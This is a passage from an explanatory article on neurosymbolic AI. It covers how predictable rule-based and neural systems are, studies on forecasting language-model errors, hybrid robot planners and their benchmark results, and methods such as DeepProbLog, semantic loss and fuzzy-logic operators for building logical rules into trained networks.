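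With other programs, people can predict the result but not the steps. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue used explicit rules and a vast search through possible moves, but its programmers could not predict which move it would make in a given position. They were weaker players than Deep Blue, and anyone who could predict its moves could play as well as it did. But they had good reason to expect that its moves would tend to lead to a win.

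The same thing happened with AlphaGo, a Go program that combined neural networks with explicit search. Its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol astonished even its creators, according to *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of symbolic methods for explaining neural networks (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026). Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect such surprises to become more common. They think the specific behaviour of a very capable AI may be unpredictable, apart from its safety, "even if the programmers do everything right".

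### Names that promise too much

Rules are easier to read than weights partly because programmers give their symbols meaningful names. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who wrote R1) warned AI researchers about this habit. He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" and may mislead a lot of people, himself included. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it understood something. His term for names like "UNDERSTAND" was "wishful mnemonics". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has since used the term for one of several common fallacies about AI, according to the web article *wishful mnemonics* (2023).

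McDermott's warning also applies to predictions. Most readers of the rule "emergency, go" would assume that `emergency` means the car is carrying someone to hospital, or something equally urgent. But if the program sets `emergency` to true whenever its microphone picks up a siren, the car will also speed through a junction when it should be making way for an ambulance. If the rule were "G0034, go", readers would have no idea what to expect and would look up the definition, which they might not bother to do when the condition is called `emergency`.

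Meaningful names are still useful, because a name that matches its definition saves people a lot of work. But a name may make a reader confident in a forecast of the program's behaviour, which depends only on the definition. In a hybrid, a trained network supplies some of the named facts, and these may have no written definition to look up.

### People and a transparent formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, on whether people predict a system better when they can see inside it. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to suit the results.

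The participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression model, a formula that multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. One version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other used these two features and six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its output. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

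In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. A comparison group had no model.

People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at guessing the model's output. This directly supports the case for readable systems, because participants were predicting the system itself. But people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula, although eight numbers are very few by the standards of an expert system. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not registered this comparison in advance, but the same pattern appeared in their second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average.

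Being able to predict the model did not make people use it better. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better to accept the model's estimates, but those who saw the simple formula didn't follow the estimates any more closely than those with the eight-feature black box.

The last two apartments were unusual, and the stranger one had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added the full amount for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. First, the numbers on the screen may have distracted people from the odd layout. Second, participants without the formula tended to assume, wrongly, that the model would allow for the layout, so they predicted too low a price from it. They could still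 see this prediction when they estimated the price themselves, and it may have pulled their estimate down towards a more sensible figure.

In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and transparency no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, transparency made them worse at this again, but the effect essentially disappeared when they saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. So people shown a transparent model can catch its mistakes about as well as others can if something makes them look at the case first.

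The researchers themselves easily foresaw the mistake. They read the formula, saw that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and designed apartments to exploit this, which they note would have been harder with a black box. Transparency thus helped people who were looking for failures and had time to think, but not people who were paid a few dollars to work through a list of apartments.

These results cover only one formula in one kind of task, and the participants were not experts. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that decision trees and rule lists might give different results. In one respect, the formula should be easier to predict than a set of rules, because each feature always adds the same amount and no feature overrides another. Evidence on rules is limited. Stan and colleagues examined 273 studies that used symbolic methods to explain or constrain neural networks. Rule sets and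 decision trees were the most common form of explanation, but few researchers had tested their methods on people.

### Forecasting the mistakes of language models

Nobody can read a language model's weights as rules, so people have to predict it from its behaviour. These predictions can be useful without covering every answer. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* introduces the "validity envelope", the conditions under which people can predict that a system will work. A user who knew that a model was always right about easy questions could rely on it for those and check its other answers.

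In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for such a safe zone in 32 models from 2020 to 2023, including two versions of GPT-4. They tested the models on additions of up to 100 digits, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical tasks such as reformatting a timetable. For each task, they found a measure of difficulty that matched what people expected to be hard, such as the number of carries in an addition. They also worded every question in 15 ways.

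People's sense of difficulty was a reasonable guide to the models' errors. In nearly every case, the models got more questions wrong as the questions became harder for humans. But there was hardly any level of difficulty at which mistakes were rare enough for users to stop checking. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and easy questions remained a problem. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails at "Add 3913 and 92", and then succeeds when the user types "3913 + 92 =".

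Early models often gave no usable answer to a question they couldn't handle, which warned the user. Later models, trained to follow instructions, usually gave a plausible wrong answer instead. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, people judging the models' answers often accepted wrong ones. They reliably caught errors only in easy additions and in a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple.

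These results are now dated. Zhou and colleagues excluded models that use external tools or more sophisticated reasoning techniques. Many newer models use these, and they might behave differently. But higher accuracy alone would not create a safe zone, since GPT-4 was more accurate than its predecessors and still lacked one on most tasks.

In a 2024 online quiz, computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people to predict whether GPT-4 would answer particular questions correctly. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), they did only marginally better than chance. *PredictaBoard* cites other research in which people who had used a model overestimated how well it would do next, especially when the model was large and the stakes were high.

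Computers might be better than people at predicting AI systems. *PredictaBoard* tests "assessors", programs that estimate from a question alone whether a given language model will answer it correctly. It uses the results of 41 models on 11,383 difficult multiple-choice questions. For each model, it trains 12 simple assessors on part of the data and tests them on the rest, which gives 492 pairs of model and assessor.

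Most assessors did about as well as guessing. One measure was the probability that an assessor rates a question the model got right above one it got wrong, which is 0.5 for random guesses and 1 for perfect forecasts. Only a few assessors came near 0.7. Assessors can also screen out questions that look risky. If users accepted one wrong answer in five, the best pairs of model and assessor could keep a good share of the questions. At one in ten the share fell sharply, and at limits stricter than one in twenty it was close to zero. The assessors also did worse on a different set of questions from the one they had trained on.

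The builders deliberately kept these assessors basic and offered them as a starting point for others. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* describes a more successful assessor, which accurately predicted results on more than 100 varied tasks and beat the models' own confidence estimates. Language models can also learn to estimate their own chances of success. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) reports that larger models were better at this, but that the skill did not carry over well to unfamiliar kinds of question. Users most need forecasts for unfamiliar cases, which is also where hand-written rules failed.

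*PIE* (2025), a paper on estimating the quality of a model's output, notes that predicting success is harder before the model has produced anything than after. A system's output can therefore be hard to predict but fairly easy to check, as the anagrams show.

None of these experiments directly compares rules with networks. Participants in the apartment study predicted the output of a formula, while Carlini's players predicted only whether an answer would be right, on a range of questions that no rule program of the 1980s could have attempted. A fair test would need a rule program and a network that do the same job about equally well. Participants would see how both systems handled the same past cases, and would also see the program's rules. They would then predict what each system would do on new cases, including strange ones.

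R1 gives a rough idea of how well people who know a system's rules might predict its behavior. DEC staff had R1's rules and a list of its early mistakes, but they still expected far fewer problems than the factory later reported. Together with the apartment experiments, this suggests that readable rules make a system easier to predict when there are few of them, or when a reader can check an important property in one place. This evidence gives little reason to think the benefit extends to thousands of interacting rules.

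## What happens when learned perception is added to a symbolic system?

MYCIN got its facts from a doctor at a keyboard, and R1 got them from a customer's order. A robot has to get them from its sensors. A robot with a symbolic-first design works in a cycle:

1. Sensors such as cameras measure the surroundings and produce numbers.
2. The perception module, nowadays usually a trained network, converts the numbers into statements such as `on(cup, table)`.
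3. A store of facts keeps these statements, together with general knowledge that people have entered.
4. A planner or rule engine uses the stored facts to choose what to do.
5. Controllers carry out the chosen actions, and the cycle starts again with new measurements.

A planner has something that MYCIN lacked, namely a description of what each action does. The description lists the facts that must hold before the action (pre), the facts it makes true (add) and the facts it makes false (del). Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, give the standard formula for the state of the world after action a in state s:

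T(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), provided that pre(a) ⊆ s

To predict the result of an action, the planner removes the facts the action ends from the current set and adds the ones it creates. For example, if a robot can put a cup in a cupboard only when it is holding the cup and the cupboard is open, the action deletes `holding(cup)` and adds `inside(cup, cupboard)`. If the cupboard is shut and opening it takes a free hand, the planner can work out that the robot should open the cupboard before picking up the cup, without anyone writing a rule for that order. The planner leaves every fact the action doesn't mention unchanged, as in R1's working memory, so its prediction is wrong if somebody else shuts the cupboard in the meantime.

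### Shakey

The Stanford Research Institute built the best-known early robot of this kind, Shakey, between 1966 and 1972. It had wheels, a television camera, a range finder and bump sensors, and it moved large blocks around a few rooms. Its map of the rooms and its knowledge of its own actions were explicit from the start. Its planner, STRIPS, introduced action descriptions of the kind shown above.

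Shakey had no learned perception. Programmers wrote routines that looked for straight edges in the camera image, and the researchers made this easier by using plain, angular blocks. The learning took place in the symbolic part, where the program replaced the particular rooms and boxes in a successful plan with variables and stored the result for reuse.

Shakey did carry out such plans, though only in rooms that its builders had designed for it. In one demonstration, it pushed a ramp up to a platform, rolled up the ramp and pushed a block off the platform. Its wheels slipped, so the program estimated how far off its position might be and took a picture of a known landmark when the estimate grew too large. After each action, another program looked for the latest point in the plan whose conditions held, so Shakey could repeat a step that had failed or skip one that had become unnecessary.

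### Soar and ACT-R

A cognitive architecture is a general framework of memories and reasoning processes, to which programmers add the knowledge for each task. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom started one of the most influential, Soar, in the early 1980s. Soar uses production rules. When the rules don't settle what to do next, Soar treats this as a new problem, solves it, and writes a rule that gives the answer directly next time. After that, reading the original rules is no longer enough to know the whole program.

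Soar's largest early success came in 1997, when a version with more than 5,000 rules flew hundreds of missions as a simulated military pilot. It needed no real perception because the simulator supplied the facts about other aircraft. Laird's group later built Rosie, which controls a tabletop robot arm. Rosie uses simple learned classifiers to recognise the colour, size and shape of blocks, and people teach it new words and tasks by talking to it. It has learned dozens of games and puzzles this way, though with few objects and a cooperative teacher.

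ACT-R, which John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University, is mainly a theory of human thought. Its rules and facts are explicit, but each fact also has a numerical activation that rises when the program uses it and fades over time. Random noise in the activation sometimes makes the program fail to retrieve a fact, much as people forget, so two runs of the same model can differ. ACT-R's main results are close matches to people's response times and errors in psychology experiments. In these simulations, the software usually gives the model a description of what is on the screen. In 2008, researchers presented a proof of concept that joined ACT-R to Leabra, a neural network model of the brain. Leabra recognised objects while ACT-R directed a search through a virtual environment.

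Researchers can also try to extract symbols from a network that already controls a robot. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for information about objects, their relations and the progress of actions in the hidden layers of OpenVLA, a network that turns images and instructions into robot movements. A cognitive architecture could then monitor this information. But a second network or a formula has to infer such symbols from the first network's numbers, and these inferences can be wrong, like any other perception.

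### Hyperon and Cyc

OpenCog Hyperon is a more ambitious project, led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Its core is a large graph that stores facts, rules and programs in the same form, and a programming language, MeTTa, that searches and rewrites the graph. One of its reasoning methods gives a statement two numbers, for how likely it is and how much evidence supports it. Neural networks, including language models, are meant to handle perception and language. Goertzel and colleagues' 2023 account of Hyperon mainly describes a design and a research programme. The developers have since released working software, but they have not achieved the human-level intelligence they are aiming for. Hyperon's programs can rewrite themselves, which would make their behaviour harder to predict by reading them.

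In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Marcus proposed joining language models to Cyc, Lenat's store of commonsense knowledge. The learned part, which here would read text instead of images, would translate an English sentence into Cyc's logical language, and Cyc would check the result against what it already contained. For example, if a model wrote that someone gave a speech the year after his death, Cyc could reject the claim and cite the rule that dead people don't give speeches. Lenat and Marcus also suggested using the language model to propose new facts for Cyc, and using Cyc's conclusions to train language models. They argued from Cyc's existing abilities and did not report an experiment with a combined system. Cyc would check the translation rather than the original sentence, so if the model translated wrongly, Cyc might approve a claim that wasn't in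 the original.

### How small errors add up

In all these designs, the planner treats the facts from perception as true, or as true with a stated probability. If a plan depends on n facts, and perception gets each one right independently with probability p, the chance that all of them are right is pⁿ.

| Facts the plan needs | All right, if each is 99% reliable | All right, if each is 95% reliable |
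|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |

Perception would need to be 99.74% reliable on each fact to get all 20 right 95% of the time. A perception module that scores very well when tested on its own can therefore be too unreliable for a long plan.

In practice, perception errors are rarely independent. Suppose a camera system gets all 20 facts right in clear air and fails only in fog. If there is fog 5% of the time, all 20 facts are right 95% of the time. Some wrong facts are also harmless, but others can lead a planner with perfect logic to a bad plan.

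One remedy is to pass the network's probabilities on to the planner. With 20 independent facts at 95% each, the planner can calculate that at least one is probably wrong and choose a more cautious action. But 20 yes-or-no facts allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible situations, and finding a plan that works well across all of them soon becomes impractical as problems grow. The probabilities also have to be accurate. If the network assigns 99% to facts that are true only 90% of the time, the planner will calculate an 82% chance that all 20 are right, when the real chance is 12%.

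The robot can also take three independent looks at each fact and go with the majority. Its reliability on each fact then rises from 95% to 99.3%, and its chance of getting all 20 facts right rises from 36% to 86%. This works much less well if the same problem causes errors in several looks. Albinhassan and colleagues' system checks objects from several viewpoints and sometimes picks one up to confirm where it is, but it can still miss a fork that blends into the tabletop unless it gets close.

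Replanning, which Shakey's designers already used, deals with errors after they happen. It works only if the robot notices the error, which again depends on perception, and can undo the damage. A robot that has put the wrong dish in the oven may not be able to undo it. Replanning also makes the robot's actions harder to predict, because each step depends on what the robot sees after the last one.

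*Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that combines several of these ideas. A graph of the task would determine which steps are allowed next, a memory would record what has happened, and the system would use cameras to check the result of each step, including steps done by people. The researchers have not yet tested the complete system. Their 75 trials on a real robot tested only whether visual cues helped a network put surgical instruments in the right place. With a ring drawn around the target in the camera image, the robot succeeded in all 25 trials. The same network without the ring succeeded in 20 of 25, and all five failures were objects put in the wrong container. A third version, which learned from the cues during training but no longer needed them, also succeeded in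 all 25.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The main alternative to these designs in robotics is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without a separate planner. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a hybrid with π0, a well-known VLA, on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of pieces from one place to another, one at a time, and must never put a larger piece on a smaller one. Three pieces take at least seven moves, and four take at least 15. The researchers used a simulated robot arm and replaced the usual discs and rods with coloured blocks and marked areas, which are easier to handle.

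Two versions of π0 were trained on 300 demonstrations. One received only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi", while the other received a correct plan one step at a time. The hybrid had a symbolic planner, a network that located the blocks in the same camera images, and separate trained controllers for the movements. It was trained on 50 demonstrations of stacking blocks, none of which showed the whole puzzle.

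| | Hybrid | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks, a task not in training | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy for training | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
| Energy per attempt, three blocks | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

The hybrid used about 80 times less energy for training than π0 alone, and about ten times less for each attempt at the three-block puzzle. Its training took 34 minutes, compared with more than a day and a half for each version of π0. The training figures cover only the additional training for this task, not the energy used to create π0.

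The hybrid's higher success rate on single moves explains much of its advantage on the three-block puzzle. If moves succeeded independently, the hybrid would complete all seven moves 0.99⁷ = 93% of the time and π0 alone 0.87⁷ = 38% of the time, close to the actual 95% and 34%. But π0's failures weren't independent. Many of its attempts failed within the first four of 14 steps (picking up and putting down a block are separate steps), and most that got past this point finished the puzzle. Duggan and colleagues report that π0 mainly failed at precise movement, not at choosing the order of moves. It often tried again after missing a block, but kept missing.

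The results for π0 with a correct plan support this. If planning had been the main problem, the plan should have helped, but π0 did worse with it than without it. Duggan and colleagues found this surprising, and suggest that π0 alone had partly memorised the three-block sequence, while the version with the plan had to follow more varied instructions. With four blocks, both versions seemed to carry out the three-block solution, even though one was receiving the right instructions.

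The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of symbolic planning, because the hybrid's controllers also had an easier task. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, explains that the symbolic description of an action determines which objects its controller receives information about. When the robot moves block 1 to platform 3, the controller gets the positions of that block and platform relative to the gripper, and nothing about the other blocks. The symbols may have helped as much by simplifying the controllers' input as by producing the plan.

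It is harder to say how much information the hybrid had about the task. Nobody wrote out the puzzle's rules for it, but the training data included a graph of possible transitions between arrangements of blocks. In Lorang and colleagues' method, people label each demonstrated skill and use pictures to identify matching arrangements. A solver then finds the simplest set of action descriptions that reproduces the graph. The method assumes the graph is complete and free of errors, so illegal moves are absent from it. A person with a complete map of the legal moves could also work out the rules. At test time, a user specified the starting arrangement and the goal in a form the planner could use.

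The researchers made some effort to keep the comparison fair. They gave π0 six times as many demonstrations, including complete solutions, and used a robot arm from its earlier training. They kept a default setting in its training software that didn't suit their data, but found that turning it off didn't change the overall pattern. The choice of task still favoured the hybrid. The Tower of Hanoi has a few fixed rules without exceptions, while VLAs are appealing because they might follow many different instructions in many places. The experiment shows that a hybrid can be a better choice for a robot that follows a known procedure, at least in simulation.

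Marcus welcomed the results in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* as further evidence that neural networks generalise badly. He wrote that VLAs worked fine on small versions of the puzzle and broke down on larger ones. However, π0 failed about two-thirds of the time even with three blocks. Marcus also acknowledged that the hybrid was "purpose-built", and that a general system would have to work out what each occasion required.

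Duggan and colleagues also tested whether models that take images and text could replace the symbolic planner. GPT-5 produced the best possible plan in 42 of 50 cases and an invalid plan in the other 8, while two much smaller models never produced a valid plan. GPT-5 came out in 2025, so newer models may well do better.

### Household tasks

Albinhassan and colleagues' experiments separate planning from perception more clearly. Their system does chores, such as heating food and putting it on a table, in two household simulators, VirtualHome and ALFWorld. It chooses whole actions like "open the fridge", and the simulator carries out the movements.

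First, a model that can process images explores the rooms and records the facts the task requires. Then a language model writes a plan, but a symbolic description of the household limits what it can write. At each step, the program works out which actions are possible in the current state and gives zero probability to any word that wouldn't lead to one of them. If the fridge is shut, the model can't write that the robot takes milk out of it. A search procedure tries many continuations and looks for one that reaches the goal.

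Albinhassan and colleagues used Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion weights. The table gives results for the largest Qwen model and for Google's Gemini 3 Flash choosing one action at a time. In the last four rows, the planner always started from the same recorded facts, so only the planning differed.

| Method | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen chooses each action directly from images | 62.5% | 26.9% |
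| Gemini chooses each action directly from images | 91.0% | 50.8% |
| Qwen plans from recorded facts, without limits or search | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| The same, with limits on actions | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| The same, with search | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| The same, with limits and search | 99.0% | 95.5% |

In ALFWorld, recording the facts separately was not enough, and neither limits nor search helped much on its own. Limits ensure that each action is possible, but a robot could still open and close the fridge repeatedly without making progress. Search helps find a sequence of actions that makes progress, but it wastes effort on impossible actions if nothing excludes them. The smallest Qwen model with the complete method scored 94.5% and 90.3%, well above the largest one without it.

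The hybrid again had a lot of help. It was given a correct description of what every action requires and does, while the models choosing actions directly had to infer this from general knowledge and the simulator's error messages. People had also written the program that guides its exploration, and a fixed procedure translated each goal into logic. But neither system could see the simulator's list of objects or possible actions, and Gemini's 91% in VirtualHome suggests that a good enough model can infer many of the rules. To use the method in a real kitchen, someone would first have to write an accurate description of everything the robot could do there.

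The system guarantees that every action in a plan is possible according to the symbolic description. The actions will also be possible in the household if the description is correct and perception has identified the right objects. The system doesn't guarantee that the plan will reach the goal. Once exploration ends, it produces a complete plan from its best estimate of the facts and doesn't provide for new observations along the way. Across the three sizes of Qwen, perception caused failures in about 2.3% of tasks in VirtualHome and 4.5% in ALFWorld. In another 1% of ALFWorld tasks, the system had the right facts but didn't reach the goal.

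### A real robot arm

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did test their hybrid, NS-VLA, on a real robot arm. It is closer to a neural-first design because a VLA still controls the arm. A hand-written grammar splits the instruction into steps, using seven operations such as "pick", "place" and "close". The VLA then receives the current step along with the full instruction. The system moves to the next step only when a trained classifier labels the current one complete and, for some operations, the gripper also meets a set condition. For "pick", the gripper must have received the command to close while its fingers remain apart, which suggests that something is between them but doesn't show whether it is the right object.

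On a real robot arm, NS-VLA succeeded in 60 of 100 trials, while the same kind of vision-language-action model without the symbolic parts succeeded in 40. The trials covered ten tasks, with ten attempts at each.

| Type of task | NS-VLA | VLA alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | 22 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Move | 18 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Place | 20 of 40 | 12 of 40 |

A difference this large is unlikely to be pure luck, but it may not come from the plan. Zhu and colleagues prove that NS-VLA behaves exactly like a VLA with the same weights when an instruction has only one step. The "pick" tasks appear to have only one step, yet NS-VLA did 20 percentage points better on them, as it did on the other two types. Differences in how the two networks were trained, or chance, would have to explain at least that part of the gain.

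The simulated results raise similar doubts. On tasks with several steps, NS-VLA scored 42% and the plain VLA 29.3%. But the plain VLA's score is the average of three training runs with different random starting points. One run failed completely, scoring 0%, and the other two scored 42.5% and 45.5%, slightly better than NS-VLA. On altered versions of the tasks, NS-VLA led by 51.8% to 45.4%, but Zhu and colleagues used only the failed run for the tasks with several steps. On the remaining 900 cases, the plain VLA succeeded 545 times and NS-VLA 542.

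When Zhu and colleagues removed the plan from the finished system, success on multi-step tasks fell only from 40.6% to 38.0%, and given the uncertainty, the plan might have made no difference. Removing the stage where the network practised in simulation and learned from its successes lowered success by 12.4 points. The plan may have mattered more during training, when it let the network learn the same operation from different tasks. Even without the practice stage, NS-VLA averaged 41.2% over three training runs, against 29.5% for the plain VLA, though the failed run accounts for much of that gap as well.

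The grammar is less brittle than an expert system's rules in one respect. If it can't break down an instruction, the VLA carries on without a plan. But the plan can't change during a task. If the robot moves to the next step too early, it can't go back, and if it finds a drawer unexpectedly shut, it can't add a step to open it.

### Success rates and forecasts

None of these researchers measured how well people could predict their systems, and the success rates are a poor substitute. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* penalizes bad forecasts, and the penalty averages p(1 − p) for someone who knows only that a system succeeds with probability p. For the three-block puzzle, this is about 0.05 for Duggan and colleagues' hybrid and 0.22 for π0 alone, so the hybrid is easier to predict. For four blocks, it is 0.17 for the hybrid and zero for π0, which is easier to predict because it always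 fails.

People could make better predictions if they knew more about each attempt. They could read the hybrid's list of moves before the arm started, which nobody can do with π0. In Lorang and colleagues' experiments, the hybrid failed only when a movement didn't have its intended effect, never because of a mistake in the plan, so people could expect a dropped or misplaced block but not a planned illegal move. Reading the plan still wouldn't help them predict which attempts would fail, because it lists the same moves whether or not the gripper is about to drop a block.

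A user of Albinhassan and colleagues' system might learn to expect trouble with small objects that match their background, and put the forks on a dark cloth. The user could then predict some failures in practice. The separate record of perceived facts makes this easier, because the user can see that a fork is missing from it before the robot sets off.

Such records are useful only if they are accurate. NS-VLA displays which step the robot is on, and Zhu and colleagues checked this display against the simulator. In 68.2% of the cases where the display moved on to the next step, the robot had finished the previous one or did so shortly afterwards. Without the gripper rule, the figure was 23.2%. Even with the rule, an operator who relied on the display would have been misled nearly a third of the time.

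## How are logical rules built into a trained network?

Developers of hybrids usually label only the final action for each training image, so the network gets no direct information about the concepts. A rule can supply some of that information. If the car should have stopped, and it may stop only for a red light or a pedestrian, then the image must contain at least one of them. DeepProbLog, the semantic loss, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning all use this kind of inference to train a network, but they differ in what happens to the rule after training.

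### Adding up the possibilities

ProbLog is a programming language that combines logical rules with facts that have probabilities. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, extended it so that neural networks can supply the probabilities. In near-English, a program for the car would look like this:

```
red_light(Image), with a probability from the network
pedestrian(Image), with a probability from the network
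stop(Image) if red_light(Image)
stop(Image) if pedestrian(Image)
```

DeepProbLog is the best-known of a family of systems that use probabilistic logic. Marconato and colleagues give their central formula as

p(y | x; K) = (1/Z) Σ_c 1{(c, y) ⊨ K} · p(c | x)

- x is the input, here a dashcam image.
- y is a possible output, here "stop" or "go".
- K is the knowledge, here the stop rule.
- c is one combination of concept values, such as "red light, no pedestrian", and Σ_c adds up the terms for all combinations.
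- p(c | x) is the probability the network gives that combination for this image.
- 1{(c, y) ⊨ K} is 1 if the combination and the output together satisfy the rule, and 0 if they don't.
- Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all the outputs add up to 1.

For the earlier driving example, with independent probabilities of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, the sum covers four combinations:

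| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Action consistent with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The first three add up to 0.92, or 1 − 0.1 × 0.8. Z is 1 because each combination allows exactly one action. Without the "only if" half of the rule, a clear road would allow both actions. The totals would then be 1 for "stop" and 0.08 for "go", and dividing them by Z = 1.08 would give about 0.93 and 0.07.

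DeepProbLog gets the same answer without listing every combination:

1. It collects the rules and facts that the question depends on, and runs the networks to get their probabilities.
2. It rewrites them as a single formula, here red_light ∨ pedestrian.
3. It compiles the formula into a circuit in which no case counts twice.
4. It works through the circuit, multiplying at each "and" and adding at each "or".

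Without the third step, the program would add 0.9 and 0.2 and get 1.1, because it would count the case with both a red light and a pedestrian twice. A suitable circuit for the car is red_light ∨ (¬red_light ∧ pedestrian). Its two halves can't both be true, so the program can safely add 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.2.

This arithmetic is smooth, so the training program can work backwards through it to the network. A small increase in the red-light probability raises the probability of "stop" by 0.8 times that amount, and a small increase in the pedestrian probability raises it by 0.1 times that amount. If the correct action is "stop", training pushes both probabilities up, the red light's eight times as strongly. If the correct action is "go", it pushes both down, because only a clear road is consistent with going.

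Manhaeve and colleagues tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, labelled only with their sum. Their program contained the rule for addition and had to learn to read the digits. It learned faster and became more accurate than ordinary networks that sorted each pair directly into one of the 19 possible sums. With a small change to the rules, a model trained on single digits could also add three-digit numbers. It was somewhat less accurate at this, because longer numbers have more digits to misread.

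### A penalty for breaking the rule

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, put almost the same sum to a different use. Their semantic loss is a penalty that grows as the network's output becomes less compatible with a rule. It is proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability of satisfying the rule:

semantic loss = −ln Σ_c 1{(c, y) ⊨ K} · p(c | x)

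The correct action for the car is "stop", so the penalty is −ln 0.92, or about 0.083. If the correct action were "go", the penalty would be −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. The training program multiplies the penalty by a weight the engineers choose and adds the result to the network's ordinary training loss.

In the version that Marconato and colleagues describe, the network outputs both the concepts and the action. The ordinary loss trains it to output the right action, while the semantic loss trains its concepts to agree with that action. After training, the network outputs the action without using the rule.

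The semantic loss uses a more limited logical language than DeepProbLog. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) explains that the semantic loss is limited to propositional logic, which works with a fixed list of statements. DeepProbLog uses first-order logic, whose rules can contain variables, and this let its addition program handle numbers of different lengths.

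Even a simple rule can help when labels are scarce. Xu and colleagues trained a network on images of digits, only 100 of them labelled, with the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%, because the penalty for breaking the rule, called the semantic loss, pushed the network to favour a single digit for each unlabelled image. The logic may explain only part of the gain, since an older penalty that discourages uncertainty reached 96.3%. When all the images had labels, the semantic loss made almost no difference.

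Two harder tasks measured how often the network obeyed its rule. In one, the network had to find the shortest path between two points on a small grid with some links missing, and the rule required the output to be a real path between those points. In the other, it had to predict a person's ranking of four types of sushi from their ranking of six others, and the rule required the output to be a valid ranking.

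| On test examples | Paths, no penalty | Paths, with penalty | Sushi, no penalty | Sushi, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output obeys the rule | 6.99% | 69.89% | 2.72% | 55.28% |
| Whole output is correct | 5.62% | 28.51% | 1.01% | 13.59% |
| Individual yes-or-no entries are correct | 85.91% | 83.14% | 75.78% | 72.43% |

The penalty greatly reduced violations, but about 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings still broke the rule. Xu and colleagues deliberately used difficult rules and simple networks, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a modern network would break a rule. They do show that a network trained on a rule can still break it often.

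### Degrees of truth

*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The system gives every statement a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true) and replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic. The number calculated for a rule measures how well the network's output satisfies it, and training adjusts the network to increase that number.

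Fuzzy logic has several versions of "or". *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) compares many of them, including the three below, which the software package *LTNtorch* (2024) also provides. The last two columns show the rate at which the result rises when one input rises slightly.

| Version | a or b | Result for 0.9 and 0.2 | Effect of red light | Effect of pedestrian |
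|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | a + b − ab | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Gödel | the larger of a and b | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b, up to a maximum of 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

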